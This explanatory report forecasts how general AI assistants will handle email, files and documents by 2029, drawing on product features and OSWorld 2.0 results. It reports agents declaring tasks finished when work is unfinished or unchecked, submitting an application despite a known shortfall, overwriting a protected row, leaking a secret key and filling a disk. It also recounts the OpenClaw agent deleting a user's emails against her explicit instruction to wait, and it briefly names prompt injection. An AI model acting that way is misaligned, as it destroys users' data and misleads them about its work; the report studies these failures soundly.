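# AI assistants for email, files and documents on personal computers: what to expect over three years

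## What it means to delegate a computer task to an AI assistant

An AI assistant, or agent, is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions on a computer as well as write text. For example, it can open a mailbox, find an invoice and file it, whereas a chatbot can only explain how to do so. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all offer assistants aimed at ordinary office work as well as programming.

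One forecast is that by December 2029, three years from now, a general assistant on an ordinary computer will carry out multi-step tasks across email, files and documents, with a person reviewing the work before anything consequential happens. "General" excludes tools built for one job, such as software that only reads invoices. An "ordinary computer" is a Windows or Mac machine that somebody already owns, with their own mail account and disorganized folders.

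Delegating a computer task to an AI assistant means giving it a goal and letting it choose and carry out the steps. A step is a single action, such as one click, one command or one call to a program. *Work Agents*, a survey of the research by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), describes how delegated digital work proceeds: a requester states what should be done, the agent acts on files, applications and records to do it, and the result is checked against the request. If the user still has to say which folder to open and which button to press, the user is choosing the steps and has delegated little more than the typing.

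### One task, from request to sent email

Suppose the owner of a small business gives an assistant this request: "find this quarter's invoices in my email, save them to a folder, total them in a spreadsheet, write a one-page summary and send it to my accountant". This routine quarterly task involves a mailbox, a file system, a spreadsheet, a document and another person. It has six stages, each of which may take one step or several dozen.

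| Stage | What the assistant has to do | Consequential? |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search the mailbox for the quarter and separate real invoices from receipts, reminders and duplicates | No |
| Save | Download each attachment into a folder under a sensible name | Only if it overwrites or deletes a file |
| Total | Read supplier, date, currency and amount from each invoice, enter them in a spreadsheet and add them up | No |
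| Summarise | Write one page on what the figures show | No |
| Draft | Find the accountant's address, write the message and attach the summary | No, while it stays a draft |
| Send | Send the email | Yes |

A consequential action is one that is hard to undo, affects other people, spends money or discloses information. Sending the email meets all of these criteria except spending money. A small change of method can make some of the other stages consequential too. For example, if the assistant shares a link to the folder instead of attaching a file, it changes who can open every document in that folder, possibly before anyone has looked at the draft.

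Errors in stages that are harmless in themselves can still cause damage later. If the assistant misses an invoice, the damage occurs when the accountant receives a total that is too low. So a person who approves the final email is in effect also approving the search, the reading of amounts and the arithmetic, usually without having watched any of them.

The request also leaves open whether "this quarter" means the calendar quarter or the tax quarter, whether the owner received or issued the invoices, and whether "it" means only the summary or the spreadsheet too. Xu and colleagues use the term *work openness* for how much an agent must discover and interpret during the work because nobody specified it beforehand. They pair it with *work persistence*, which concerns when the responsibility ends. As worded, the invoice task ends once the email has been sent. If the owner added "and deal with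 any questions", the task would stay open for weeks, and the assistant would have to keep track of what the accountant had asked and what was already settled. A forecast about tasks that end on delivery is much easier to satisfy than one about tasks that continue afterward.

As the example shows, the forecast combines six separate conditions. The assistant needs the *ability* to produce a correct email from the request. It needs *repeatable success*, because an owner who gets the right total in three quarters out of four still has to check all four. It needs *sound approval*, which means that it must stop before sending and show the owner enough to reveal a wrong total or a wrong recipient. It needs *security*, because anyone can send mail to the mailbox it reads, including mail with text disguised as an instruction (an attack known as prompt injection). The *cost*, including subscription,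 usage charges and the owner's checking time, must be lower than the cost of doing the job by hand. The last condition is *actual use*, since people may not use the assistant even if it meets the other five.

Some of these conditions can hold without the others, and most evidence bears on only one or two of them. For example, a good benchmark score is evidence of ability, while a sales figure is evidence of use but almost no help in judging whether anybody reads the draft before it is sent.

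### The working loop

Xu and colleagues divide the assistant into two components. The *model* interprets information and proposes what to do next. The *harness* is the conventional software around the model that assembles the material the model works from, carries out the actions the model proposes and recovers when something fails. Because the model alone produces only text, the harness has to turn "search for messages containing 'invoice' since 1 October" into an actual search of the mailbox.

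The model and the harness work in a loop of observing, deciding, acting and checking. For the invoice task, the harness might start by passing the model the owner's request and a list of available tools. The model proposes a mailbox search, and the harness runs it and returns 31 messages. The model compares them with the request and, because several look like payment reminders, proposes opening only the messages with attachments. The harness does that and returns the contents. Each pass produces a new observation that shapes the next decision. The loop stops when the model judges the task complete, when the assistant needs something from the owner, or when it reaches a limit on time or spending.

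Checking can happen inside the loop or after it, and Xu and colleagues give it a compact definition:

*S = V(T, E₀, τ, E, O)*

Here *S* is the assessment and *V* the verification procedure. *T* is the task, *E₀* the state of the workspace at the start, *τ* the record of actions and feedback so far, *E* the state of the workspace now, and *O* the outcome delivered. In practice, a proper check covers the state of the mailbox and the folders, which an assistant's closing message of "all done" does not show. The survey gives the example of AndroidWorld, a set of test tasks on a phone, where a messaging task counts as complete only if the phone's message database contains the intended message. For our invoices, the equivalent would be to count the files in the folder against the messages in the mailbox, recompute the total, and open the sent-mail folder to see what went to whom.

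The assistant's working memory is mostly text. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one pass to the next, so on each pass the harness supplies the request again, together with earlier actions, their results and any notes. This material is the model's *context*. Its size is limited, and on a long task the harness has to shorten or drop older material, so an amount from the fourth invoice may be gone by the time the assistant writes the summary. An assistant that enters each figure in the spreadsheet as it goes is much safer, because it can reopen the spreadsheet later.

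An assistant can't look up some information again later. Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* that files, background processes, open browser tabs and login cookies all affect a task on a live computer, but only part of that state is observable at any moment, and some of it can't be observed after a subtask ends. In their system, a manager model splits the task among several assistants, records what each one found, and decides which new or changed files to keep and hand to the next. A single assistant working through invoices also needs to keep track of its findings and files, though in a simpler way.

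An assistant may also remember information after the task ends. According to *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Anthropic's help page for its assistant, cloud sessions share a memory with the user's ordinary chats, and the user can view, edit and delete it. Government ID numbers and financial account numbers are never saved there. So the accountant's name might carry over to next quarter, but the bank details on the invoices should not. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* says that its assistant's remote browser saves cookies, including sign-in details, for later sessions unless the user deletes them.

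### Screen control, connectors and commands

An assistant can act on a computer in three main ways, and most products now mix them.

**Screen control** means operating programs as a person does, by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The software takes a screenshot, the model produces some reasoning and one action, and the software executes the action and takes a new screenshot. The great advantage is that the assistant can in principle click anything a person can, including an internal dashboard or a fifteen-year-old accounting package that software can't access any other way.

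It is slow, though, because every click or burst of typing needs its own pass through the loop. Koh and colleagues measured a median of 26.6 minutes per task for a single assistant running Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on desktop tasks, and 162 minutes on a set of long web-browsing tasks. Commercial assistants run other models on other hardware, so their times will differ, perhaps by a lot, but they also need a separate pass for each action.

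Screen control also fails in ways that connectors and commands don't, such as when a window moves, a pop-up covers a button or a page loads late. Digital Matters' *Claude Computer Use* (2026) describes two failures from Anthropic's list of software changes for October. In one, the assistant took over the user's keyboard when a dropdown menu opened, and in the other, it entered text twice in a busy web page. Anthropic fixed both within the month, but an amount entered twice in an invoice ledger can look fine at a glance.

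Delegating a task can also expose private information, because the assistant takes screenshots that capture whatever is visible. Anthropic therefore advises users to close sensitive files first. It also warns that the assistant works in the user's applications without a sandbox (a sealed-off area where mistakes can do no outside harm).

**Connectors** are software links that let the assistant read or change mail, files or calendars without using the screen. Many follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. With a connector, the assistant can search for messages with attachments since 1 October in a single request and get structured results listing the sender, date, subject and attachment. Anthropic describes connectors as the fastest and most reliable path. In its example, pulling messages from Slack, a workplace chat program, takes seconds through the connector, while navigating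 the program on screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often.

A connector can take only the actions that somebody has built and somebody else has allowed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), a log of product changes, records that OpenAI added the ability to draft emails and create documents through its Microsoft and Google links in March 2026. The new actions stayed off until a company's administrator enabled them, and some customers needed a further approval on Microsoft's side before new users could connect. In April OpenAI added sending from shared Outlook mailboxes, but in plain text only. Connectors therefore tend to fail because a permission is missing, a sign-in has lapsed, or nobody has built the action. These failures are irritating, but users usually notice them, whereas a misplaced click can go unnoticed.

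**Commands and code** are the third way. The assistant writes an instruction for the computer's command line, or a short program, and runs it. One program can rename forty files, extract the text from forty PDFs and write the results to a spreadsheet in a few seconds. It can also calculate totals, which a language model may get wrong if it adds the numbers itself. Commands work very well on files and can also control any program with a command interface, but they work poorly with programs that have only windows and buttons. A mistake can affect many files at once. A wrong naming rule misnames all forty, and if it gives two invoices the same name, one may overwrite the other without warning.

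Office work needs the screen less than one might expect. OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of 369 tasks on a desktop computer running Ubuntu Linux, was designed to test screen control. In a May 2026 experiment, *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) tested two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, inside the test machines of a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. They received the ordinary task instructions and no special component for controlling the screen. Codex completed 54.0% of the tasks and Claude Code 49.9%. After an audit of the results, the figures rose to 71.8% and 68.5%, compared with about 78% for the same companies' models working through the screen.

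The audit adds roughly 18 points to each score. The command line handles about seventy percent of these supposedly screen-based tasks if you accept the audit, and about half if you don't. Either number is high for a test built around mouse and keyboard. I'm less sure the result applies to an office laptop, where the mail sits in a company account and the IT department may have locked the command line.

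This is mildly good news for the forecast, which does not depend entirely on screen control. In our invoice task, the assistant could use a mail connector for the search, code to save and total the invoices, and a connector again for the email. It would need to control the screen only when a supplier sends a link to a customer portal instead of a PDF.

The idea of mixing methods dates back to at least 2025, when OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* quoted the company describing a task that moved from a browser to a downloaded file, to a terminal command and back to the browser. Later that year, *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that offered connectors alongside the screen, on the grounds that earlier tests had mainly measured screen skills. Anthropic now has its assistant use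 a connector if one exists, otherwise a browser, and the screen itself only as a last resort.

### What is on sale in late 2026

Four companies offer a general assistant that covers mail, files and documents. Anthropic has Claude Cowork. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July, and *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its scope. Google has Gemini Spark, and *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) announced the addition of control of Mac programs in November. Microsoft made Copilot Cowork generally available in June (*Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, Microsoft, 2026), and separate documentation lists what it does in each program. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer screen control on the Mac. The table leaves out Apple's own assistant, Siri.

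| Product | Mail | Files | Documents | Screen control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork (Anthropic) | Gmail and Microsoft 365, through connectors | Files on the computer; Google Drive and Microsoft 365 | Formatted reports from local files and connected tools | Mac and Windows, in beta, on individual paid plans |
| ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | Gmail and Outlook | Files on the computer; Google Drive and SharePoint | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | In the desktop app |
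| Gemini Spark (Google) | Gmail: search, summarise, label, draft, reply, forward | Google Drive: search, read, rename, delete | Google Docs, Sheets and Slides: create and edit | In the Gemini app for Mac, for paying subscribers |
| Copilot Cowork (Microsoft) | Outlook: sort, delete, draft, reply, forward, send | OneDrive and SharePoint folders | Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF | Web pages only, through the Edge browser, in early access |

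In theory, these products already cover nearly every stage of the invoice task. Microsoft's list comes closest to including them all: searching the organisation's mail and files, creating a folder, building an Excel workbook, writing a Word document, and sending an email after the user agrees. The owner's invoices would have to be in Outlook and OneDrive, so a business that uses Gmail would need a different product. OpenAI also offers ChatGPT inside Microsoft's programs. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list a ChatGPT sidebar for Word in September, installed through the same add-in as the ones for Excel and PowerPoint.

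The phrase "on an ordinary computer" can mislead, because much of the work happens on remote servers. Copilot Cowork runs on Microsoft's servers, does not store files locally, and keeps going when the laptop is off. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) advertises that Spark also works in the background with the laptop closed. Anthropic moved most Claude work to the cloud on 6 October, according to Digital Matters. Screen control still requires the computer to be awake with the Claude app open, and Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* lists the same requirement for web browsing. It seems fair to count a cloud assistant toward the forecast as long as the user hands over the task from their own machine and it concerns their own mail and files. But an assistant that runs entirely in the cloud can't reach a folder of invoices stored only on the laptop unless the owner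 uploads it.

The phrase "on sale" can also mislead, because some of these products are limited to certain countries or customers. Google describes Spark as experimental and in early development, and as of August did not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. OpenAI also left out the EEA, Switzerland and the UK when it brought screen control to Windows in May. Gemini's new Mac feature works across files, programs and websites in a background window, but only for paid subscribers (Levytam, 2026, *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You*). In October, Google presented a more ambitious agent for businesses that handles tasks across Google Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365 (Kurian, 2026, *Gemini at Work 2026*). Only enterprise customers in a private preview can use it (Sood, 2026, *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at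 work*).

Microsoft's autumn conference best illustrates the gap between announcement and product. Spataro's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026) announced general availability for Home, a starting screen that combines ordinary chat with Cowork, while Autopilot was only beginning to reach customers in the early-access programme. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 separate features among the announcements, of which 76 were generally available, most of them for Microsoft's cloud-computing customers rather than people working in Word, Excel or Outlook. For those users, Office Watch found two features that had actually arrived, Home and the editing of Office files inside the Copilot app, which Microsoft (2026) confirms rolled out in November.

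The companies' figures for actual use are large and hard to interpret. Microsoft reported in June that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were using Copilot Cowork. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) gave a figure of nearly 80% in November. These figures count companies, so a firm may be included whether it runs a small trial or gives the assistant to everybody. OpenAI's July figure is more useful because it counts people. Codex, its coding agent, had more than five million weekly users, and more than a million of them were using it for work outside software development. Neither company has published how many users let the assistant send anything.

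## How well assistants complete long computer tasks

Researchers test assistants with computer-use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically marked tasks. Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can discard after each attempt and replace with an identical copy. Testers set up the machine's starting state, such as its files, open windows and email messages, and give the assistant an instruction like one a user would type. When the assistant stops, a program checks whether the result on the machine meets the task's requirements.

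The checker usually looks at the final state and ignores the steps taken to reach it. Writing a fair checker is hard. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a checker that looks only at the waypoints would also accept a driving route. A checker that is too strict fails good work over a harmless difference in formatting.

### Short tasks: from 12% to 90%

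OSWorld, the screen-control benchmark mentioned earlier, came out in 2024. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, built it with several partners. Most of its tasks are small jobs in free programs, such as adding page numbers to a document, and the median task takes a person about two minutes. In 2024 people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%.

Some OSWorld tasks soon became impossible because websites changed their layouts or began to show CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep software out). In July 2025 XLANG Lab released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, after working through more than 300 problems with the tasks, the checkers and the test machines. Scores from before and after that date aren't strictly comparable.

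By August 2026 the best assistants were close to the maximum score on the corrected version as well. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the results that the OSWorld team has verified, ranks a system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent first at 90.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in a single run. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists similar figures from the companies themselves, with 86.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and 85.0% for Claude Mythos 5.

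These scores are well above the human baseline, but they are a limited measure of how well assistants do office work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, reviewed the benchmark in 2025 and estimated that about 10% of the tasks contained serious errors. If that is still true, an assistant that did every task correctly would score only about 90%. Epoch AI also found ambiguous instructions, tasks that depended on live data, and frequent changes to the wording of tasks, which make it hard to compare results over time. About 15% of the tasks needed only the command line, so they barely tested screen control.

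Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified in the first half of 2026, but the tasks in that benchmark are short. On tasks that take a person an hour or two, its best result was 20.6%.

### Longer tasks: OSWorld 2.0

The second figure comes from OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026. It has 108 tasks, each a complete piece of work. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls, or steps, per task, compared with about 30 on the original. About 65% of the tasks require at least two programs or web services.

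XLANG Lab also made the test environment more realistic. It built 31 imitation websites, including a mail service, a bank and a team chat, and filled them with records whose names, dates and amounts are consistent. In some tasks, a new message arrives while the assistant is working and changes what it should do. In others, necessary information is missing, and the assistant can ask a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answers only from a short list of facts.

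A task has about 27 checkpoints on average, each testing one requirement of the finished work. Ordinary code checks most of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the rest, which include checks such as whether an email suits the occasion and account for about 12% of the total score. Yuan and colleagues compared its grades with those of human markers on a sample of 20 tasks, and the two agreed on 98.5% of checkpoints.

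The benchmark yields two scores. As Epoch AI defines them, binary accuracy is the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed per task. In the same run, Opus 4.8 had a binary accuracy of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%.

Thirty of the 108 tasks involve editing images, video, audio or 3D models rather than working with mail and documents. In one, the assistant must black out every spider in a video game clip. These tasks don't seem to lower the overall scores much. On the 46 tasks that require comparing several sources, such as receipts and bank charges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed 13% in full, about the same as on the whole benchmark.

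### A submitted claim that scores zero

One of the tasks is much like the invoice job. A researcher who has attended a conference in San Diego and given a talk at Stanford asks the assistant to file the expenses claim. The receipts are in the mailbox, the charges are in an online bank account, and the rules are in a long policy document that is already open.

In the attempt that Yuan and colleagues describe in detail, the assistant took 493 steps. It began with the policy, which gives a separate account code for each type of expense. It then opened the emails one by one. The receipt for a four-night stay listed $1,846.00 for the nights, a service fee, taxes, and a total of $2,353.99, which was the correct amount to claim. The assistant found the employee number in an old expenses report, the only place it appeared. It matched the flights and the lodging against the bank account, and wrote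 a short program to assemble three supporting documents. Then it filled in five expense lines, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim.

The assistant received a partial score of 0.76. It had entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. The full-completion measure gives no credit for partial work, so the attempt counts as zero.

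Whether the partial or the full-completion score matters more depends on who looks at the work next. The partial score is the better guide if a person reviews the claim before it goes out and spots the wrong location, because the assistant has still saved most of an afternoon. But the reviewer has to find that one field among dozens of correct ones, in a form that looks finished. If nobody finds it, the employer gets a wrong claim with the researcher's name on it. The forecast assumes a reviewer, so neither score is enough on its own. The full-completion score is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on the reviewer catching the error.

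If an assistant had a 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, its chance of completing a whole task would be 0.548²⁷, or about one in eleven million. Opus 4.8 completed about one task in five, so its mistakes must be heavily concentrated in some tasks, while it gets others entirely right. That is fairly encouraging for delegation, provided that the user can tell in advance which tasks it will get right.

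### Full-completion scores since June 2026

Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* has the fullest list of later full-completion scores. Snorkel AI, a data company, is a research partner in the benchmark, so it is independent of the companies that make the models but not of the test. The final column of the table below, calculated from the two scores, shows the average share of checkpoints passed on tasks that the assistant did not complete.

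| Model, at its highest effort setting | Reported by | Full-completion score | Partial score | Average on uncompleted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |

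Opus 5 appears twice at every effort setting, with one entry 3 to 13 points above the other, and Snorkel AI does not explain why. The most likely reason is a change in the test. Steel.dev notes that XLANG Lab's releases of 24 June and 8 August differ in tasks and grading, and warns against mixing them. The best full-completion score therefore rose over the summer from 20.6% to between 31% and 44%, and some of the increase to 44% may come from repairs to the benchmark. Because the test has only 108 tasks, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

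Scores from the companies' own runs fall in a similar range. According to Steel.dev, Meta reported a full-completion score of 32.0% for Muse Spark 1.3, and Simular, a co-author of the benchmark, reported 28.3% for its agent Sai. Anthropic reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but it changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run, so the figure is not directly comparable with the others.

As models improve, they complete more tasks, and the tasks they fail are closer to complete (final column). An uncompleted task from GPT-5.5 met about 42% of the requirements, so a reviewer would often see at once that something was missing. In the higher entry for Opus 5, the figure is 60%. People who review an assistant's work will have fewer failures to catch, but each one will probably be harder to spot.

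Companies have mostly reported partial scores for the models of autumn 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists partial scores on the offline set of a newer version of the test, OSWorld 2.1. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 87.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 79.5%. The table does not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, which came out later that month. Because the 89.3% is a partial score on a newer version, it does not show that the rate of finished work has quadrupled from June's 20.6%.

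It is possible to estimate what full-completion score lies behind Fable 5.2's result. If *P* is the partial score, *F* the full-completion score and *u* the average on uncompleted tasks, then

*P = F + (1 − F)u*, and therefore *F = (P − u) / (1 − u)*.

With *P* at 0.893, a *u* of 0.60 gives a full-completion score of 73%, and a *u* of 0.80 gives 47%. The value of *u* has risen with each stronger model, so the true score is probably between these figures. The offline set also seems easier than the full benchmark, since Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% on it and 77.9% in Anthropic's earlier run on OSWorld 2.0. A reasonable guess is that Fable 5.2 would fully complete between half and two thirds of the June tasks. That would be a large improvement in five months, but at least a third of the tasks would still have something wrong.

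Speed has improved along with accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and earns a higher partial score (72.6% against 65.7%). OpenAI ran these tests itself, on the offline tasks of the August release.

### How much the length of a task matters

Yuan and colleagues had two people estimate how long each task would take a skilled user, then grouped the results by estimated time. The table gives the full-completion scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

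| Time for a skilled person | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Completion rates fall gradually as tasks lengthen to about two and a quarter hours, and steeply after that. The groups are small, so one task changes a group's score by about five percentage points, and a model with a true completion rate of 15% on the longest tasks could still complete none of the 17 by chance. But none of the four models tested completed any task in the longest group.

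Most people would do the invoice task in an hour or less, which puts it in the first two rows. The leading models of spring 2026 failed about four times out of five even on the tasks in those rows, so length can't be the whole explanation. Of the tasks a skilled person could do in under half an hour, Yuan and colleagues rated only 11% as easy for the models and 44% as hard. Some of these tasks involve a pop-up that keeps moving. A person closes it without thinking, but an assistant that works from screenshots clicks where the pop-up was a few seconds ago.

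Forecasters often use the time a person needs for a task to predict when models will be able to do it. The evaluation group METR found that, for software tasks, this time predicts fairly well whether a model will succeed. On OSWorld 2.0, it predicts how many steps the model will take but is a much weaker guide to whether the model will succeed. Some short, dull office tasks will therefore probably stay difficult for longer than the trend in programming implies.

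Letting the assistant work for longer doesn't help much either. In Snorkel AI's results, Opus 4.7 fully completed 4.6% of tasks with a limit of 150 steps, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. Raising the limit from 300 to 500 steps increased its partial score from 39.8% to 49.1%, so the extra steps got more of each task done but very rarely fixed the final mistake. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% of tasks at all three limits.

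### How long tasks go wrong

Yuan and colleagues attribute the assistants' failures mainly to how they handled information over hundreds of steps. In most failed attempts, the assistants could operate the programs well enough.

The assistants failed to follow constraints that the user had stated plainly, such as a file format or a file-naming rule, partly because of the limited context described earlier. In the expenses claim, the assistant did this with the daily allowance and the attachments.

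They also missed information that arrived partway through. In a task about purchase orders, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the assistant is dealing with another request, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's late approval of one purchase. The evidence that such messages are especially hard is weaker than this example suggests. Only ten tasks change while the assistant is working, and both models fully completed three of them, a better rate than they achieved overall.

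Another common failure was guessing instead of asking the user. In one task, the assistant has to apply for visa paperwork, but the proof of funds falls short. The weaker models submitted the application anyway. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the simulated user for a corrected certificate, checked the new one and then submitted. It still lost points because the checker rejected an acceptable form of one answer. Only six tasks test whether the assistant asks, which is too few to estimate precisely how often it guesses.

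The evidence is strongest on skipped checks. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the behavior in every attempt by four models, and people verified the labels. In 90 of its own 108 attempts, GPT-5.5 stopped or declared the task done with important work unfinished or the result insufficiently checked. It ran out of steps in only one, so it nearly always had room to check again. Opus 4.7 did the same in 86 of 108 attempts, although it ran short of steps or time more often. All four models spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

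The same labels give some reason to think the scores were too low. In about 40% of the attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, a mismatch between the work and the automatic scoring plausibly contributed to the failure. That contribution is only plausible, and the labels overlap, so most of these attempts may also have had real errors. But the 40% figure fits with the jump in scores that seems to have followed the August changes.

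An assistant can get a perfect score and still cause harm, because the benchmark checks for side effects separately. In one task, an assistant uploaded a software project as asked but also published a secret access key with it. In another, it found that the disk had about 398 megabytes free and still went ahead with a 372-megabyte download, which filled the disk.

All of these diagnoses come from models released before the summer of 2026. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and the increase in full completion suggests that newer models lose fewer details or check more of their work, though the scores alone can't show which. The difference matters to users because an assistant that checks its work is also more likely to report a problem it can't fix.

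### Other tests of long work

OSWorld 2.0 mainly tests screen control, which office assistants often avoid by using connectors and code. Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks with checkable results, is closer to how they work. Only about a third of its public tasks depend mainly on graphical software, and assistants may use commands, files and web access for the rest. On version 1.1, Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Fable 5.2. These are among the few whole-task results for the newest models, and are near the bottom of the range estimated above for Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.0.

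Assistants score lower on tests set in particular business departments. Snorkel AI has built several in which an assistant must gather scattered evidence, follow a company's rules and update its records. The best pass rate on a first attempt is 18.4% for sales operations, 25.1% for finance, 30.5% for insurance underwriting and 46.0% for legal work. The leading model varies by department, with Grok 4.7 ahead in underwriting and Gemini 4 Argon in legal work, so a buyer can't simply pick the model with the best overall reputation.

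The steepest recent improvement is in freelance work. The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that clients had previously paid professionals to do. In Anthropic's own runs, the score rose from 17.9% with Fable 5.1 to 41.3% with Fable 5.2, about ten weeks later. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the score rose from 31.4% to 51.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored slightly higher at 53.9%. Few of these tests existed two years ago, and at this pace assistants may be near the maximum score on some of them well before December 2029.

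## Email, files and documents compared

A missed benchmark checkpoint counts the same whether the assistant misspelled a folder name or emailed the wrong client. For the computer's owner, the email is much worse, because a folder can be renamed in a second and a sent email can't be taken back. The harm from a mistake depends largely on how soon somebody notices it and whether they can reverse it, and email, files and documents differ a lot in both respects.

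### Email

Searching a mailbox changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo, but the result is harder to check than it looks. If the assistant searches for invoices and returns 31 messages, the owner can go through them and discard the payment reminders. But the owner can't tell from the list that it is missing an invoice a supplier sent from a private address under the subject line "as discussed". To find that invoice, the owner or the assistant needs a record from outside the search, such as a bank statement or last quarter's list of suppliers.

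Sorting email depends on the owner's habits, which the assistant can partly learn from existing folders. Most sorting mistakes are easy to reverse. Archiving and deleting both clear messages from the inbox, but archived messages stay in the account indefinitely, while Gmail permanently removes deleted ones after 30 days in the trash. A filter can do more damage than either because it also acts on future messages. If the assistant mistakes a supplier's emails for a newsletter and sets up a filter to archive them, the owner may miss a final demand for payment next quarter.

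Drafting a reply often requires information that the mailbox doesn't contain. Suppose a supplier asks why an invoice is unpaid, and the mailbox's owner has agreed with the supplier by phone to hold the payment until a replacement for a faulty delivery arrives. An assistant that sees only the messages has reason to draft an apology with a payment date, which would concede the owner's side of a dispute. A program can confirm that the draft has the right invoice number and amount, but only somebody who knows about the call can see that the draft is wrong. A more capable model won't solve this unless it also asks the owner or has access to notes of the call.

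An email can sit in drafts for a week without doing harm, but sending it is the only step in ordinary email work that can't be reliably undone. Gmail's "undo send" only delays the message by up to 30 seconds. Outlook can try to recall a message, but only from mailboxes within the sender's organization, which excludes the accountant in our invoice task.

A second email can usually correct a wrong total, but it can't do much about a folder of bank details sent to the wrong person. The common mistakes are the ones people already make: writing to someone with a similar name, replying to everyone on the thread, attaching an old version of a file, or leaving internal remarks in the quoted text. The sent-mail folder would show any of these, but only after the email has gone out. Egbon (2026), in *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox*, therefore advises against letting the assistant send email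 without the owner's approval.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

An approval rule protects the mailbox only if the assistant follows it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.) According to TechBriefly (2026), the assistant had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue then connected it to her larger main inbox and asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

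The assistant began deleting anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was working on.

Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, puts the number in the hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete the emails. Yue's own posts are the main evidence, and it is unclear how much of the mail she recovered. She could have restored the messages within minutes if the assistant only moved them to the trash, but recovering permanently deleted messages would have depended on the mail provider or a backup.

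Yue suspected that her main inbox was too large. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the inbox's size triggered compaction, which shortens older material when the context is full. Yue said this removed the instruction to wait. Another user suggested that she might have told the assistant elsewhere to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already deleted every such instruction she could find, but might have missed one.

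Her request was very cautious, since it asked only for suggestions. The weeks of good results probably gave no warning because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. The rule against acting was a sentence in the context, so the software could drop it as easily as a subject line. A mail connector without permission to delete would have protected the messages whatever the context contained.

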